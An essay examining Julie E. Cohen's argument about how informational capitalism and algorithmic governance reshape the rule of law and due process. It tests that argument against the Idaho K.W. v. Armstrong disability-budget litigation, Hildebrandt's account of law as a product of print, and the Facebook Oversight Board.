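# Julie E. Cohen on the Rule of Law and Due Process under Algorithmic Governance

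## What is Cohen's argument, and what does she mean by the rule of law?

Julie E. Cohen is an American professor of law and technology at Georgetown University. She writes about privacy, surveillance, intellectual property and the governance of information networks, and much of her work since the mid-2010s concerns how digital technology affects legal institutions. Her main statement of this work is the book *Between Truth and Power* (2019). In it, she argues that American courts and regulators took much of their present shape from the conflicts of the industrial age, and that they are now changing again because a different kind of economy has developed and the firms that lead it have learned to use the law.

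Cohen calls this economy informational capitalism, meaning that control of data and information networks is a main source of profit and power. One of its products is algorithmic governance, in which states and firms use automated, data-driven processes to sort people, hand out benefits and burdens, and enforce rules.

In Part I of the book, Cohen examines who has gained and who has lost entitlements, the rights, privileges and immunities that determine what one party may do to another. American law, for instance, leaves platform companies largely free to collect and process personal data, and section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute, protects them from most civil liability for what their users post. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal philosopher who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2020, gives the example of patents, which companies came to collect in large portfolios as bargaining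 chips, a use that has little to do with rewarding inventors.

Part II covers what happened meanwhile to the institutions that might have kept such power in check. It has a chapter each on courts, regulators, transnational bodies (many of which govern by setting technical standards) and fundamental rights. The chapter on regulators shares its title with an earlier article, *The Regulatory State in the Information Age*, in which Cohen (2016) had already described the new style of regulation as informal, dependent on networks of technical experts, hard for outsiders to observe and easy for industry to capture. In the last chapter, *The Future(s) of Fundamental Rights*, Cohen describes how the older system for enforcing human rights is breaking down, and how managers, technical experts and optimists about corporate responsibility are taking its place.

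### The law in the background

Cohen writes for lawyers and assumes they know some American doctrine. The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In practice, this mainly means that the government must follow fair procedures, telling people what it proposes to do and giving them a chance to be heard.

Due process protection peaked with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York's welfare officials could stop a family's payments before holding a full hearing. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, since a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited. Officials had to give timely notice with the reasons for the proposed cut. The recipient could appear in person, offer evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial decision-maker then had to decide based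 on the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons and evidence behind the decision.

Six years later the Court pulled back. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned disability benefits, and there the justices found that a written exchange before the cut-off, with a full hearing afterwards, was enough. They reached that result by weighing three things:

- how much the affected person stands to lose;
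- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
- what the government has at stake, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards.

According to a New York University course outline by Kaplan, the Court distinguished the two cases because disability decisions rest mostly on doctors' reports, claimants can add to their own files, and someone who loses disability payments may still have savings or be able to turn to welfare. The outline also lists common criticisms of the test, including that nobody knows how to weigh a person's dignity against an agency's budget, and that such a loose cost-benefit calculation can produce almost any result. Courts still use the test, and it gives an agency an obvious argument for minimal procedure whenever the agency can present its method as accurate and a hearing as expensive.

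Due process in this sense protects individuals whose own cases are being decided. The main federal safeguard for rules that bind everybody is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency that wants to make a binding regulation must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain the final version. People harmed by the regulation can generally challenge it in court, and judges can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily or outside its powers. Agencies also issue guidance documents and interpretations. As DeMuth (2019) points out in *Can the Administrative State Be Tamed?*, these lack the legal authority of formal rules but still affect what private parties do. The public-comment requirement mostly does not apply to them, and this gap matters a good deal for Cohen's argument.

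### Law as a set of organisations

Scholars of law and technology usually ask how law should respond to a new device or business. Cohen (2021), in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, traces that habit to two founding texts of the field. Joel Reidenberg's article "Lex Informatica" (1998) examined how governments could build public policy into technical standards. Lawrence Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) presented software as a regulating force alongside law, markets and social norms. In Cohen's view, neither Reidenberg nor Lessig considered that networked technology might reshape the legal institutions that respond to it.

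Cohen starts by defining a legal institution as one whose outputs are made binding by political authority. Some legal institutions, such as courts and agencies, are also organisations, with goals, internal rules and staff. Others, such as contract law, are bodies of rules, though these depend on certain kinds of organisation to interpret and apply them. Her thesis applies a familiar kind of inquiry to law. Historians and sociologists have long studied what happens to companies when they adopt new ways of recording and managing their work, and courts and agencies, as organisations, have adopted many of the same tools.

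One of her examples is the court order. Suppose a judge finds that a company's automated system breaks the law and orders the company to fix it. If the order concerned a factory pipe or a printed contract, someone could check once whether the company had obeyed. But a data-driven process keeps changing as it runs, so someone with access to the system and the skill to understand it has to keep monitoring compliance. A traditional court has neither the staff nor the routines for this. If it supervises the order seriously, it begins to work like a different kind of institution. If it hands the supervision to auditors, it also gives them much of the real power over the outcome.

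Cohen (2018), in *Introduction*, an essay partly adapted from the book, rejects technological determinism and the picture of technology as an irresistible force and law as an immovable object. People can configure information technology in many ways, which gives well-resourced parties many chances to shape it. Interested parties also fight within legal institutions over what counts as normal business and what counts as harm. Hildebrandt, who disagrees with Cohen elsewhere, praises the book for refusing to assume that either technology or economics determines the outcome in advance.

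### Three forces that shape the change

Why, then, do institutions change in one direction and not another? In the introduction to Part II, Cohen names three influences.

Courts and agencies can only do what their procedures allow, and they inherited many of those procedures from the industrial era. An American federal court cannot investigate a complaint itself or give advice on a hypothetical question. An agency needs a formal grant of power before it can exercise discretion, and judges must be able to review how it uses that discretion. Cohen argues that these limits reflect a particular liberal idea of what government should be kept from doing, and that people trained within them come to see them as the natural limits of law. The inherited procedures therefore restrict both what reformers can do and what they can imagine doing.

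Cohen also argues that experience and money give some parties an advantage. She draws on Marc Galanter, a law-and-society scholar whose 1974 article asked why the "haves" tend to come out ahead. Galanter contrasted people who go to court once with "repeat players" who go often. An insurer with thousands of similar claims can settle the ones it might lose badly and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent, while a claimant with one case wants to win that case. Over the years, the insurer can therefore influence the rules as well as win cases, without bribing or deceiving anyone. Cohen's repeat players are platform firms, data brokers, financial firms and owners of large intellectual property portfolios. She adds that existing entitlements add to this advantage. Once the law has treated data collection as ordinary business for long enough, judges and regulators need a special reason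 to interfere with it.

The last influence is technology, together with beliefs about what it is good for. Officials buy information systems to help an institution do its existing job, and the systems then begin to alter the job. How they alter it depends partly on managerialism, the belief that management techniques such as metrics, audits and compliance routines are the best way to handle public tasks. Cohen ties managerialism closely to neoliberalism, in the sense of bringing market methods and a competitive spirit into government. She says the beliefs that guide the use of new tools often, but not always, come from managerialism. That qualification is fair, because an agency may automate when it has ten times the claims and half the staff, and its managers may have no theory of government. Still, somebody has to decide what the system will measure, and a manager who has to report on speed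 and cost will tend to choose those measures.

### The control revolution

The 2021 essay examines the technological part of this story more closely. Its central term comes from James Beniger, whose book *The Control Revolution* (1986) described how information technology suddenly gave industrial firms a much greater capacity for detailed oversight. Cohen draws three lessons from Beniger and from the labour historians who wrote on related subjects. She goes through law field by field and does not pair each lesson with a single example, but each is easiest to see in a particular field.

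The new technology changed how organisations produce goods. Mechanised factories generated far more information than workshops had, and managers could study the settings of a single machine or seasonal demand across a continent. The nearest legal parallel is surveillance. Police once had to follow a suspect, tap a line or carry out a search, and each was a separate act that took officers' time. They can now remotely gather the digital traces of people's movements and communications. Cohen observes that some of these practices have come under new managerial oversight, while others seem unconstrained by existing constitutional and statutory protections.

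It also changed what they produce. When companies could manage food over long distances, they moved towards processed goods in standard packages, sold in self-service supermarkets. Regulators have changed in a similar way. Faced with complicated, data-heavy industries, they increasingly issue guidance, statements of best practice and negotiated consent decrees instead of formal rules and definite enforcement orders. The gap in the Administrative Procedure Act matters here because an agency that governs by guidance can usually skip the public-comment stage, and a company that negotiates a decree has a say in its terms that the public lacks.

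Finally, the control revolution raised the question of who production was meant to benefit. The new systems needed managers, and the historians Cohen cites, Harry Braverman and Sanford Jacoby, showed how this suited owners who wanted to take control of work away from workers. Cohen compares this to how disputes are now settled. Companies handle large numbers of small consumer and workplace complaints outside the courts. In mass litigation, the parties build elaborate settlement schemes that judges supervise mostly in name. Compliance auditors, specialised arbitrators and litigation financiers make a living from these arrangements, which rarely produce a published opinion that later claimants could cite.

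The third parallel is the weakest. Braverman and Jacoby could trace shifts in control over a century of labour history. In law, Cohen reports that the new ways of settling disputes have drawn both praise and criticism, and that scholars still disagree about whom they serve. She also calls the industrial outcome historically contingent, so we cannot predict from it alone who will prevail in law. The comparison makes it plausible that managers and investors have captured legal institutions, but showing that they have requires evidence from particular courts and agencies.

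A second difficulty is Cohen's baseline. She says the new arrangements barely resemble the institutions taught in law school, but the old ones did not always resemble them either. According to Democracy's *Regulating the Digital Economy*, many agencies in the first decades after 1946 made policy through individual cases and largely left the public-comment process unused. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also accept, in their reform paper *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, that many failures of American administration are older than the networked economy. Technology may have accelerated the departures from the textbook model, but this history makes it harder to attribute all of them to the control revolution.

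### What Cohen means by the rule of law

In the 2021 essay, Cohen treats the rule of law as an essentially contested concept, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for ideas whose proper meaning people never stop disputing. For her, the purpose of talking about the rule of law is to give people a way to discuss power, call it to account and restrain its systematic abuse.

In the classic version of the rule of law, as Cohen and colleagues summarise it, officials apply general rules, agreed beforehand, to particular cases, and do so consistently, openly and with an explanation. This describes a method, roughly the one a good judge follows. Cohen thinks lawyers have treated the method as if it were the purpose. Traditional tests such as generality and stability developed alongside courts and favour supervision by courts, so an institution that looks nothing like a court will tend to fail them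 even if it restrains power well. Hildebrandt, who links law more tightly to the printed text, is her main opponent on this point. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and approve an institution because it looks like a court, since autocrats set up courts and appoint judges while withholding the authority that judges need.

Cohen also asks for equality. Rules can be public, regular and free of caprice and still be deeply unjust, as when a court system imposes fines and fees that crush poor defendants. Following the legal theorist Paul Gowder, she wants the rule of law to count against such arrangements. Many legal philosophers would disagree. Joseph Raz, for example, held that the rule of law is one virtue among several and that an unjust legal system can still have it. On his view, Cohen is adding a theory of justice to a term that was useful because it was narrow. Her definition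 is also too broad to guide a designer, who cannot work out what to build from "restrain the abuse of power". She concedes this when she calls for mid-level principles that would translate the broad commitment into working requirements.

The essay mostly does not use the vocabulary of *Goldberg*, which would be one place to look for such principles. The terms "due process" and "reasoned decision" do not appear in it. Notice, as something a person is owed, comes up once, in connection with the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary code for social media companies. "Contested" describes concepts and theories, never a decision that somebody challenges. The introduction to Part II of the book doesn't use any of these terms for individual protections either. Summarizing these two texts as a case about notice, contestability and reasoned decision is therefore an interpretation. It is a reasonable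 one, since Cohen's worry about power that nobody can call to account covers a benefits cut that nobody can challenge. But it narrows her subject from the design of whole institutions to the treatment of one person by one official. The 2026 paper comes closer to lawyers' usual language. In it, Cohen and three co-authors describe "reasoned decisionmaking" as a classic ideal that does not fit much of the technical expertise agencies now depend on.

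## How does automated governance weaken notice, challenge and reasons?

The hearing that the Supreme Court required in *Goldberg* suits decisions in which an official applies a known rule to one family's file, the family can find out which rule and which facts the official used, and someone with the power to reverse the result will listen to them. In Part II of *Between Truth and Power*, Cohen examines settings where at least one of these conditions fails.

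### Where the decisions go

In her chapter on courts, *The End(s) of Judicial Process*, Cohen traces part of the problem to how judges define harm. Anyone who sues must show that the defendant caused an injury the law recognises. Data-driven systems often spread small injuries and risks across many people. Cohen argues that legal theories of causation and duty handle this badly because they treat the damage as a side effect for which nobody in particular is responsible.

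The Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), two years after the book, shows the effect. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because the company had sent their reports to outside businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false label in their files but could not sue. The Court's view has some merit, since a false label that nobody has read has not yet caused anyone to be denied a loan. But the ruling meant that most of the people affected had to wait until the error harmed them before they could challenge it.

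When a company settles a dispute through arbitration or its own complaints system, the customer may get a notice and an answer, but the company writes the procedure and usually does not have to publish its reasons. The customer loses a public forum, although this does not strictly weaken due process, which binds only the government.

Agencies can bypass public comment by buying software, as well as by issuing guidance and negotiating decrees. Cohen adds that decisions about buying software have become central to how agencies work. When officials buy a tool that scores benefit claims, somebody has to choose which facts count and how heavily. Those choices can matter more to a claimant than a regulation does, yet an agency can make them through a purchase contract, without publishing a proposal or answering objections. Third-party auditors and vendors then supply much of the information regulators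 rely on.

Cohen also warns that data-driven processes allow new kinds of cheating that are hard to detect. She cites a study by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash of diesel-emissions testing, which Volkswagen cheated by installing software that ran its engines more cleanly during tests. She also cites a source on the many fake comments, paid for by industry, that the Federal Communications Commission received when it repealed its net neutrality rules. The public had a formal opportunity to comment, but the fake comments made it much harder for officials to take in anyone's views.

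The technical standards discussed in chapter 7 bind people because they need to connect to networks that use those standards. No official addresses a decision to them personally, so there is no obvious moment for notice or a hearing. Powerful members can also dominate the drafting.

These settings all fit a point Cohen makes earlier in the book, in chapter 4, that acts can be lawlike in form but not in substance. She takes it from Giorgio Agamben, an Italian philosopher known for his work on emergency powers. A letter on official paper with a figure, a deadline and an appeals address has the form of a legal decision. But it lacks the substance if the recipient cannot learn how the agency reached the figure and nobody who hears the appeal can change it.

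### Five difficulties

In Part IV of the 2021 essay, Cohen lists five features of networked information processes that existing legal institutions handle badly. She does not match them to individual due process safeguards, so the matching here is an interpretation.

Cohen begins with the structure of networks, which have no single centre. Common standards connect a network's members, and dominant firms use contracts, trade secrets and intellectual property to control who may inspect the network. This makes decisions harder to challenge, because a person must find the body responsible, and that body must have the power to change the result. An agency that licenses its scoring system from a vendor may be unable to explain or alter it.

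People's data are also interdependent. Predictions about one person come from records about many others, and her privacy depends partly on what her relatives, friends and colleagues reveal. This weakens notice more than the other safeguards. An agency can tell a claimant what is in her own file, but strangers' records also helped to set her score, and she cannot know whether those were accurate. At a hearing she can correct only her own record.

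Machine learning also tends to reproduce past patterns, including unjust ones, unless someone constrains it. The duty to give reasons offers limited protection against this. Suppose an agency truthfully explains that applicants from a certain district received less care in the past, so the model predicts a lower need. The applicant cannot show that anyone misapplied the model. She objects to the pattern itself, but an appeals officer who can only check whether staff followed the procedure cannot act on that objection. Cohen concludes that lawmakers must be willing to reconsider the older institutions and practices that produced the data.

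People reach these processes only through interfaces. According to Cohen, even trained experts cannot fully inspect a complex model running in real time over very large data sets. Everyone else sees a score, dashboard or summary whose designer may have left out what matters, through self-interest or misjudgement. A claimant who receives reasons in this form may still be unable to test them.

Finally, the scale of automated governance mainly makes appeals an ineffective remedy. A system makes mistakes across the whole population it processes, but appeals correct them one case at a time, and only for people who notice the error and have the stamina to pursue it.

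Scale is also central to Cohen's objection to privacy laws that rely on individual control, which she makes in another 2021 essay, "How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law". These laws give each person rights over her data and leave it to her to use them. Cohen says the California Consumer Privacy Act largely leaves companies in charge of how they collect and use data, because its main mechanism is for individuals to assert their rights after the fact. For example, if one customer in a hundred refuses to let a company use her records, the company can still build a model from the other ninety-nine and apply it to her. But individual rights have uses that this argument leaves out, and the right to see and copy documents mattered a great deal in Idaho.

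### An automated budget in Idaho

*K.W. v. Armstrong* is a federal case about software that set disability budgets. Any conclusions reached by testing Cohen's argument against the case are not her own.

The plaintiffs are adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for institutional care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, but have chosen to live at home or in the community. Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare gives each of them an annual budget that caps the services they can receive. Twelve people sued in January 2012 after the Department cut their budgets, by as much as 40 percent according to the plaintiffs (Associated Press, 2016). The case later became a class action for everyone in the home and community care programme, which had 3,288 participants in July 2013.

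The US District Court for the District of Idaho described how the tool worked in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor visited the participant, filled in a form about six pages long and typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted money for each answer. One plaintiff's budget for 2011 to 2012 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments.

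The Department had changed this formula in July 2011. According to the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the constant had been $54,965.65 and fell by more than half when living situation became a separate item. The Department dropped some other items altogether, including a participant's need for help with mobility. Officials then wrote to participants that they had calculated the new figure from the needs inventory and a review of the case file, but did not explain why it had gone down. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, says on its case page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state at first called the reasons "trade secrets".

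The Ninth Circuit rejected the Department's argument that calculating a lower budget took nothing from participants, who would keep their current services for the time being and could appeal. In practice the calculated figure capped what a participant could have, so a lower figure already deprived him of property. Almost any agency that uses software could make the Department's argument by describing the computer's output as a preliminary step and reserving the word "decision" for something a human does later. The judges also held that due process requires reasons detailed enough for the person to prepare a defence. They found only that the letters probably fell short, because they were reviewing a temporary injunction and not a final judgment.

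Participants found it hard to challenge a budget. One of two programme managers first reviewed the file, and could raise the budget only for reasons of "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined in writing. If the manager refused, the participant did not learn why. A hearing officer could then uphold the decision or send it back, but could not set a different figure. Hearings usually lasted two to four hours, and the Department paid nobody specifically to help with them. The US District Court for the District of Idaho counted 859 participants who had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

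Even a well-prepared participant lacked the main evidence, the 20-page booklet in which assessors scored people's abilities. Assessors copied the scores by hand onto worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The Department let participants look at particular questions and answers but not copy them, and it kept the booklet out of hearings because the publisher was worried about its copyright. Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill applied the *Mathews* balancing test and found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest, which a protective order could safeguard.

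He also examined the data behind the formula. The Department had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010, threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and found that another 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. Department staff estimated that the tool would give 10 to 15 percent of participants too little, but they had never checked how many people actually received too little. Until the state abolished the step, staff could reconsider the computer's figure, and they raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. That percentage may overstate the general error rate if people with bad budgets were the most likely to ask for reconsideration.

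Winmill held that such an unreliable tool arbitrarily deprived people of property, violating due process. He ordered the Department to produce four plans within 90 days: to let participants use the scoring booklet on appeal, to find each participant a suitable representative, to define "health and safety", and to improve the tool and test it regularly. He also rejected the Department's third draft of its budget notice, partly because an assessor could tick a box for having "observed or verified" a change without explaining how. He sketched a better set of boxes.

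### Does the result count against Cohen?

Procedural rights still offer some protection against automated decisions. In one case, lawyers relying on *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, without a new theory of the information economy, persuaded a judge to examine a statistical model in detail, including its missing records. They obtained reasons for the participants and public access to the budget formulas. An early injunction restored people's previous budgets, and a later settlement let them keep the old figure where it was higher.

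The remedy has been much less successful. The parties settled, and the Department agreed to build a new tool, aiming to finish in 24 months. It chose the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment owned by a professional association, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. An assessor rates 49 items for the type, frequency and daily amount of support a person needs. The Department proposed to give participants all their ratings and the scoring key, but not the manual assessors use to determine the ratings.

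In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), Magistrate Judge Candy Dale found that without the manual the assessment "remains a black box for participants". They could see some of the inputs and outputs but could not show that an assessor had made a mistake. She ruled that due process might require giving people who appeal a cut access to all or part of the manual. The association refused to share it under any circumstances, although Dale noted that it was selling the manual on its website without making buyers certify their qualifications. After a further ruling for the plaintiffs, the association refused to keep working with Idaho, and the Department had to start again.

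There was still no new tool when the US District Court for the District of Idaho issued its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). Winmill called the Department's claim of substantial compliance "a close call", but he found the Department in contempt and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He had already appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the court carry out its orders. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" meant to reform whole departments. In January 2026, the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the Department as "back to square one" and offered legislators the option of withdrawing money they had approved in 2022 for services under the settlement.

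This closely resembles Cohen's account of a court that must supervise a changing system without the means to do so, though some of the delay had ordinary causes. The Department postponed the new tool on its own initiative because of conditions attached to federal pandemic money, and Winmill faulted it for not asking him to extend the deadline. American judges also supervised prisons and schools for decades, long before agencies used software of this kind. The dispute over the manual is better evidence for Cohen. A private body with no duty to the participants used its control of a document to end a public agency's project, and the court could order the agency to disclose but could not make the vendor stay. Neither the judge nor the working group that considered the tool, which included the plaintiffs' lawyers, seems to have foreseen this problem.

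The case also depended on collective action. The plaintiffs' lawyers had filed thousands of pages by 2016 and received $400,234.26 in fees for about four years' work. A participant appealing alone would not have discovered that the formula was based on 733 records.

### Repairs inside existing law

Danielle Citron, an American law professor who writes on privacy and civil rights, had already proposed many of the Idaho remedies in "Technological Due Process" (2008). The paper examined public benefits systems such as Colorado's, into which programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules, causing hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Citron wanted systems to keep audit trails so that an agency could tell a claimant which facts and rules had produced each result. Hearing officers would have to explain any reliance on a computer's finding, since people tend to trust computers too readily.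 Agencies would test their software and open its code to the public, because programmers can change a policy while translating it into code, without anyone voting or commenting on the change.

Citron and Cohen describe much the same failures, but Citron would keep the existing roles of agencies, hearings and courts and give them better tools. Audit trails and open code directly address the problem of interfaces, and testing addresses part of the problem of scale, since it can catch an error before the agency applies it to everyone. Her proposals do less about interdependent data or unjust patterns in it, because software can follow a lawful rule perfectly and still reproduce these problems. They also apply to private vendors only as far as the agency's contract does.

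Coglianese, whose work on emissions tests Cohen cites, is more optimistic about current law. In "Regulating by Robot" (2017), he and David Lehr argued that agencies can use machine learning within existing administrative and constitutional doctrine. Officials still choose the model's goal, and they can justify using it by explaining that goal, the data and the validation results, without accounting for every internal calculation. Due process under *Mathews* depends largely on the risk of error, and human officials also make many errors. An agency with a million claims may treat people more consistently with a well-tested model than with a thousand overworked caseworkers.

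This is the best available answer to Cohen's point about scale. It also partly answers her point about interfaces, because a court can review test results even when nobody can follow the model. It may help with past patterns too, if officials measure disparities in a model's output and correct for them. The Idaho case shows that this answer depends heavily on officials actually running the tests. The Department knew the tool needed recalculating every year but had not done it, and the public learned how poor the data were because the plaintiffs sued. Coglianese could fairly reply that the court then applied existing law and ordered the tests.

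Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, argued in 2026 that interpretable models can preserve due process. A person can follow how an interpretable model gets from its inputs to its result, so a claimant can see which factor lowered her score and dispute it. Garrett's argument concerns interfaces, and it undercuts Cohen's claim that even experts can't see inside these systems, at least where an agency can get good results from a simpler model.

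The Idaho budget tool was about as interpretable as a statistical model can be. It was a constant with a list of additions and subtractions, and a participant with the list and a pocket calculator could have checked it. The tool was obscure because of legal claims, not mathematics. The state withheld the formula at first, and a copyright holder later withheld the manual. The formula's simplicity helped the lawyers once they had it, because anyone could see that the constant had dropped by $30,000. But they needed the Department's data, a statistician and the power to question officials under oath to learn that most of the records behind the formula were missing or wrong.

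## Can the rule of law survive if courts and written rules are no longer at its centre?

The Idaho plaintiffs won with old legal tools: a written constitution, earlier judgments their lawyers could cite, and official letters whose wording a judge could examine closely. Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal philosopher who reviewed Cohen's book, doubts that lawyers can take such tools for granted. She thinks they grew out of writing and print, and that a society run on data may not support them.

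### Law as a product of print

Hildebrandt made this case in *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) and restated it in a lecture, *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (2016). She starts from the premise that law always exists in some medium, which affects what law can do. She borrows the term "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson for whatever an environment makes possible for the creatures in it. Stairs afford climbing to an adult but not to a baby. They don't make anybody climb, and Hildebrandt likewise denies that technology determines what becomes of law.

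Hildebrandt's next premise concerns the history of written rules. According to *Law and CS in a Constitutional Democracy* (2022), a set of slides from her research project COHUBICOL, a written rule exists apart from whoever made it, so a ruler can bind distant people he will never meet. Those people can't ask him what he meant, so they have to interpret the text, and lawyers became a buffer between ruler and ruled. For Hildebrandt, this need for interpretation makes rules contestable, because people who can read a rule differently can argue about it, even with the government that issued it.

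Law also helps people anticipate one another. Someone who signs a contract guesses how the other party, and ultimately a judge, will interpret her actions, while they make guesses about her. Sociologists call this mutual guessing "double contingency". Hildebrandt thinks law makes these guesses more reliable but not certain, since a lawyer can predict a judge's interpretation but cannot dictate it.

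Computers handle messages differently. Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of information measures a message by how surprising it is, regardless of what it means. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a certainty carries none. Engineers use the theory to strip out redundant signs and send messages faster. Hildebrandt argues that law needs some redundancy because it leaves room for more than one reading.

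She then describes A/B testing, in which a firm shows half its visitors one version of a web page and half another, keeps the version that sells more, and repeats the test with another small change. The firm announces no rule and the visitors don't know they took part, so they have nothing to interpret or object to, and the firm can anticipate their behaviour without being predictable to them. She imagines officials testing prison sentences on convicted people in the same way.

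According to Cohen's summary of the book, the traditional criteria of generality, stability and reproducibility fail in such an environment. Roughly, a rule should cover everyone in the same position, last long enough for people to rely on it, and produce the same result when somebody else applies it. A system that treats each person differently and revises itself overnight does badly on all three.

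The historical link between printing and contestability is weaker than it first appears. Roman jurists argued over legal texts long before anyone printed them, and the project's own slides group manuscripts with the printing press. If contestability depends on writing in general, computers need not destroy it. The Idaho budget formula was software, yet once lawyers had it, they could read it and challenge it as they would a statute. Hildebrandt's argument applies better to a system that nobody could usefully write down, or one that would change before anyone finished doing so.

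### What Cohen and Hildebrandt disagree about

Cohen overstates her disagreement with Hildebrandt when she says in the 2021 essay that, if Hildebrandt is right, the project of rebuilding the rule of law for the digital era is doomed. Hildebrandt wants lawyers and computer scientists to reinvent the rule of law's protections together, an approach she calls "legal protection by design" and discusses in *Saved by Design?* (2017). In *Law As an Affordance* (2016), a reply to five critics including Cohen, she makes the milder claim that nobody can assume decisions will stay testable and contestable.

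Cohen had also accepted much of the diagnosis. In *Affording Fundamental Rights* (2017), she argued that legal thinking about rights must extend to what technologies make possible. In *Internet Utopianism and the Practical Inevitability of Law*, a 2019 essay adapted from the book, she described data-driven decisions as ad hoc, personalised, constantly changing and given without reasons. Citing Hildebrandt, she wrote that these traits are hard to reconcile with traditional accounts of the rule of law.

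Hildebrandt and Cohen differ mainly over what to save. Hildebrandt wants to keep the "procedural kernel" that lets people stand up for their rights against powerful actors. Cohen would accept any arrangement that restrains abuses of power, because she thinks tests such as generality and stability reflect times and places where courts were the main supervisors. New institutions might therefore borrow from fields such as information security and quality assurance. Security teams try to break their own systems before an attacker does, and quality inspectors sample output without waiting for a complaint. Either practice might have exposed Idaho's bad data years before a lawsuit did.

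But a standard that grew up around courts may also be needed outside them. A disabled person planning next year's care needs a stable budget rule, whether a judge or an engineer supervises it. General rules make it harder for an official to single out an enemy. Some of the old criteria therefore seem to be part of the purpose Cohen wants to keep, and she doesn't separate these from the ones that merely suited courts.

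### Form without authority

Cohen's second observation is that a thin version of the rule of law can make power look constrained when it isn't. To tell which institutions work, she draws on Martin Krygier, an Australian legal scholar who first asks what the rule of law is for, then which institutions might achieve it. He argues that its purpose is to temper arbitrary power. Tempered power can still be strong, but its holder can't use it at whim. Cohen adds that designers must keep applying this test, because powerful people adapt to each new constraint.

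Cohen's example of failure is the Facebook Oversight Board, a panel of legal and human rights experts that Facebook created to review some of its decisions about users' posts. In 2021, she complained that the Board took very few cases, could recommend action only on the content before it, and had no say over how Facebook amplified posts or recommended groups. She wrote that its designers had catered to "a modern-day autocrat's desire for the trappings of the rule of law".

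Cohen understates the Oversight Board's authority on one point. Under the Board's 2019 charter, its ruling on a particular post binds Facebook unless carrying it out would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Facebook may refuse. In May 2021, the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the suspension was indefinite, a penalty Facebook's rules did not include. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose two years. The Board had made Facebook act under a defined rule, though Facebook wrote that rule itself after the decision.

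Some scholars have defended the Board. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed its creation, presented it as a new kind of independent institution for judging disputes about online speech. Evelyn Douek, another scholar of content moderation, argued more modestly in 2019 that the Board could expose blind spots in Facebook's rules and that public reasoning might help users accept rules they disagreed with. Public reasoning also has some value for users whose posts have been removed without explanation.

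The company, now called Meta, extended the Board's work to its Threads service in 2024 and kept the power to make the rules. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful conduct and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. That April the Board criticised Meta for making these changes hastily, but it can bind the company only in individual cases. By Krygier's test, the Board tempers some decisions about posts but does little to temper the power behind them. Cohen's criticism therefore holds, even though she was mistaken about the details.

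In *The Future(s) of Fundamental Rights*, chapter 8 of the book, Cohen finds a related weakness in human rights practice. The 2019 essay explains much of this weakness. The human rights institutions built after the Second World War dealt mainly with states and weren't ready for corporations that control workers and communities through global supply chains. Both the corporations and rich countries resisted reforms that would have applied human rights duties to private business.

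Experts and managers gained influence through this gap. Newer human rights programmes on development rely on goals and benchmarks, which specialists write in terms that the affected populations often cannot follow or influence. Companies took up human rights as a branch of corporate social responsibility, signing up to general commitments, such as the UN Global Compact, that they may or may not honour. Cohen's closest example to her own field is the Global Network Initiative, which platform firms, academics and human rights groups founded in 2008. It was meant to coordinate resistance to censorship demands from authoritarian governments and to answer criticism of firms that had given in. She reports that compliance has been voluntary and inconsistent.

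She sees the same habit in the privacy settlements of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. A company promises to improve, and a private auditor certifies that it has, largely using standards the company defined. Outsiders can hardly verify the result.

Expertise is not itself the problem. Someone has to count the children out of school to check whether a government is keeping its promises, and a voluntary pact may be the only option when the government itself is censoring people. Cohen grants in the 2021 essay that private governance looks attractive beside authoritarian rule, but she objects to the assumption that these are the only choices, which American technology firms encourage. She has a point, but it would be stronger with an example of a public body that does the job better.

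### Does somebody have to listen?

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, poses a harder problem for Cohen because he holds that hearings and argument are part of the rule of law itself. He thinks a person facing the state's power should be able to appear before an impartial tribunal, answer the evidence, argue about what the law means and hear reasons for the result. He argues that these procedures recognise that she has her own view of her situation, so judging her is different from deciding what to do about a derelict building.

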